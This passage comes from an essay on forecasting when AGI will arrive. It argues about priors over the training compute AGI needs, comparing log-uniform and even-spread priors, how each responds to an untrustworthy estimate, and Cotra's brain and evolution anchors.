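An estimate with an error of half an order of magnitude would bring medians that were almost 27 years apart to within two and a half years of each other. Nobody has such an estimate, because nobody knows what level of capability AGI needs or whether present trends will continue that far.

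The table also assumes that forecasters trust the estimate completely. Suppose instead that they see a 1 percent chance that the method is worthless and was equally likely to produce any OOM in the range. After seeing the estimate, the log-uniform forecaster still gives it a 99 percent chance of being sound. The forecaster with an even spread over C thought a value near 10^32 was so unlikely that they now give the estimate only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being sound. The forecaster with an even spread over 1/C gives it a 31 percent chance. Realistic evidence can therefore bring moderate priors together, but it may never move the extreme ones. This is a strong practical reason to avoid even spreads over C and 1/C, even for someone who has no opinion about AI.

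### Rejecting an analogy leaves no neutral default

A critic who discards the brain and evolution as anchors still has to choose a prior, so the resulting forecast is not neutral. If the computation done by evolution is no evidence about C, we lose a reason to expect C to be near or below 10^41 FLOP, but we do not gain a reason to expect it to be higher. Someone who says "We have no idea how to build AGI, so it is probably far away" needs a prior that puts most of its probability on high values of C, such as an even spread over C or a log-uniform prior with a very high upper limit, while someone who says "We have no idea, so it could easily happen next year" needs one with much more weight on low values. Both have to defend their choice of variable and endpoints, just as Cotra had to defend comparing a computer with a brain.

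The best reply is that a log-uniform prior, even if it isn't neutral, commits the forecaster to less than a specific analogy does. For example, a forecaster who trusts one of Cotra's neural-network estimates might use a bell curve over log C centered on 10^33 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs. That curve gives about 20 percent to the OOM around its center, nearly three times the 7 percent that the log-uniform prior gives. But it gives only 0.02 percent to the highest OOM, from 10^40 to 10^41, where the log-uniform prior again gives 7 percent, about 350 times as much. It is reasonable to accept somewhat less probability on the true value of C if the analogy is right in order to avoid having far less on it if the analogy is wrong.

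This is a good argument for someone who accepts orders of magnitude as the right scale and 10^41 FLOP as the upper limit. But a forecaster who wants to commit to less would, for the same reason, favor a much higher upper limit, which would make the chance of AGI soon much lower. A forecaster who stops at 10^41 because evolution needed no more than that is relying on the analogy again.
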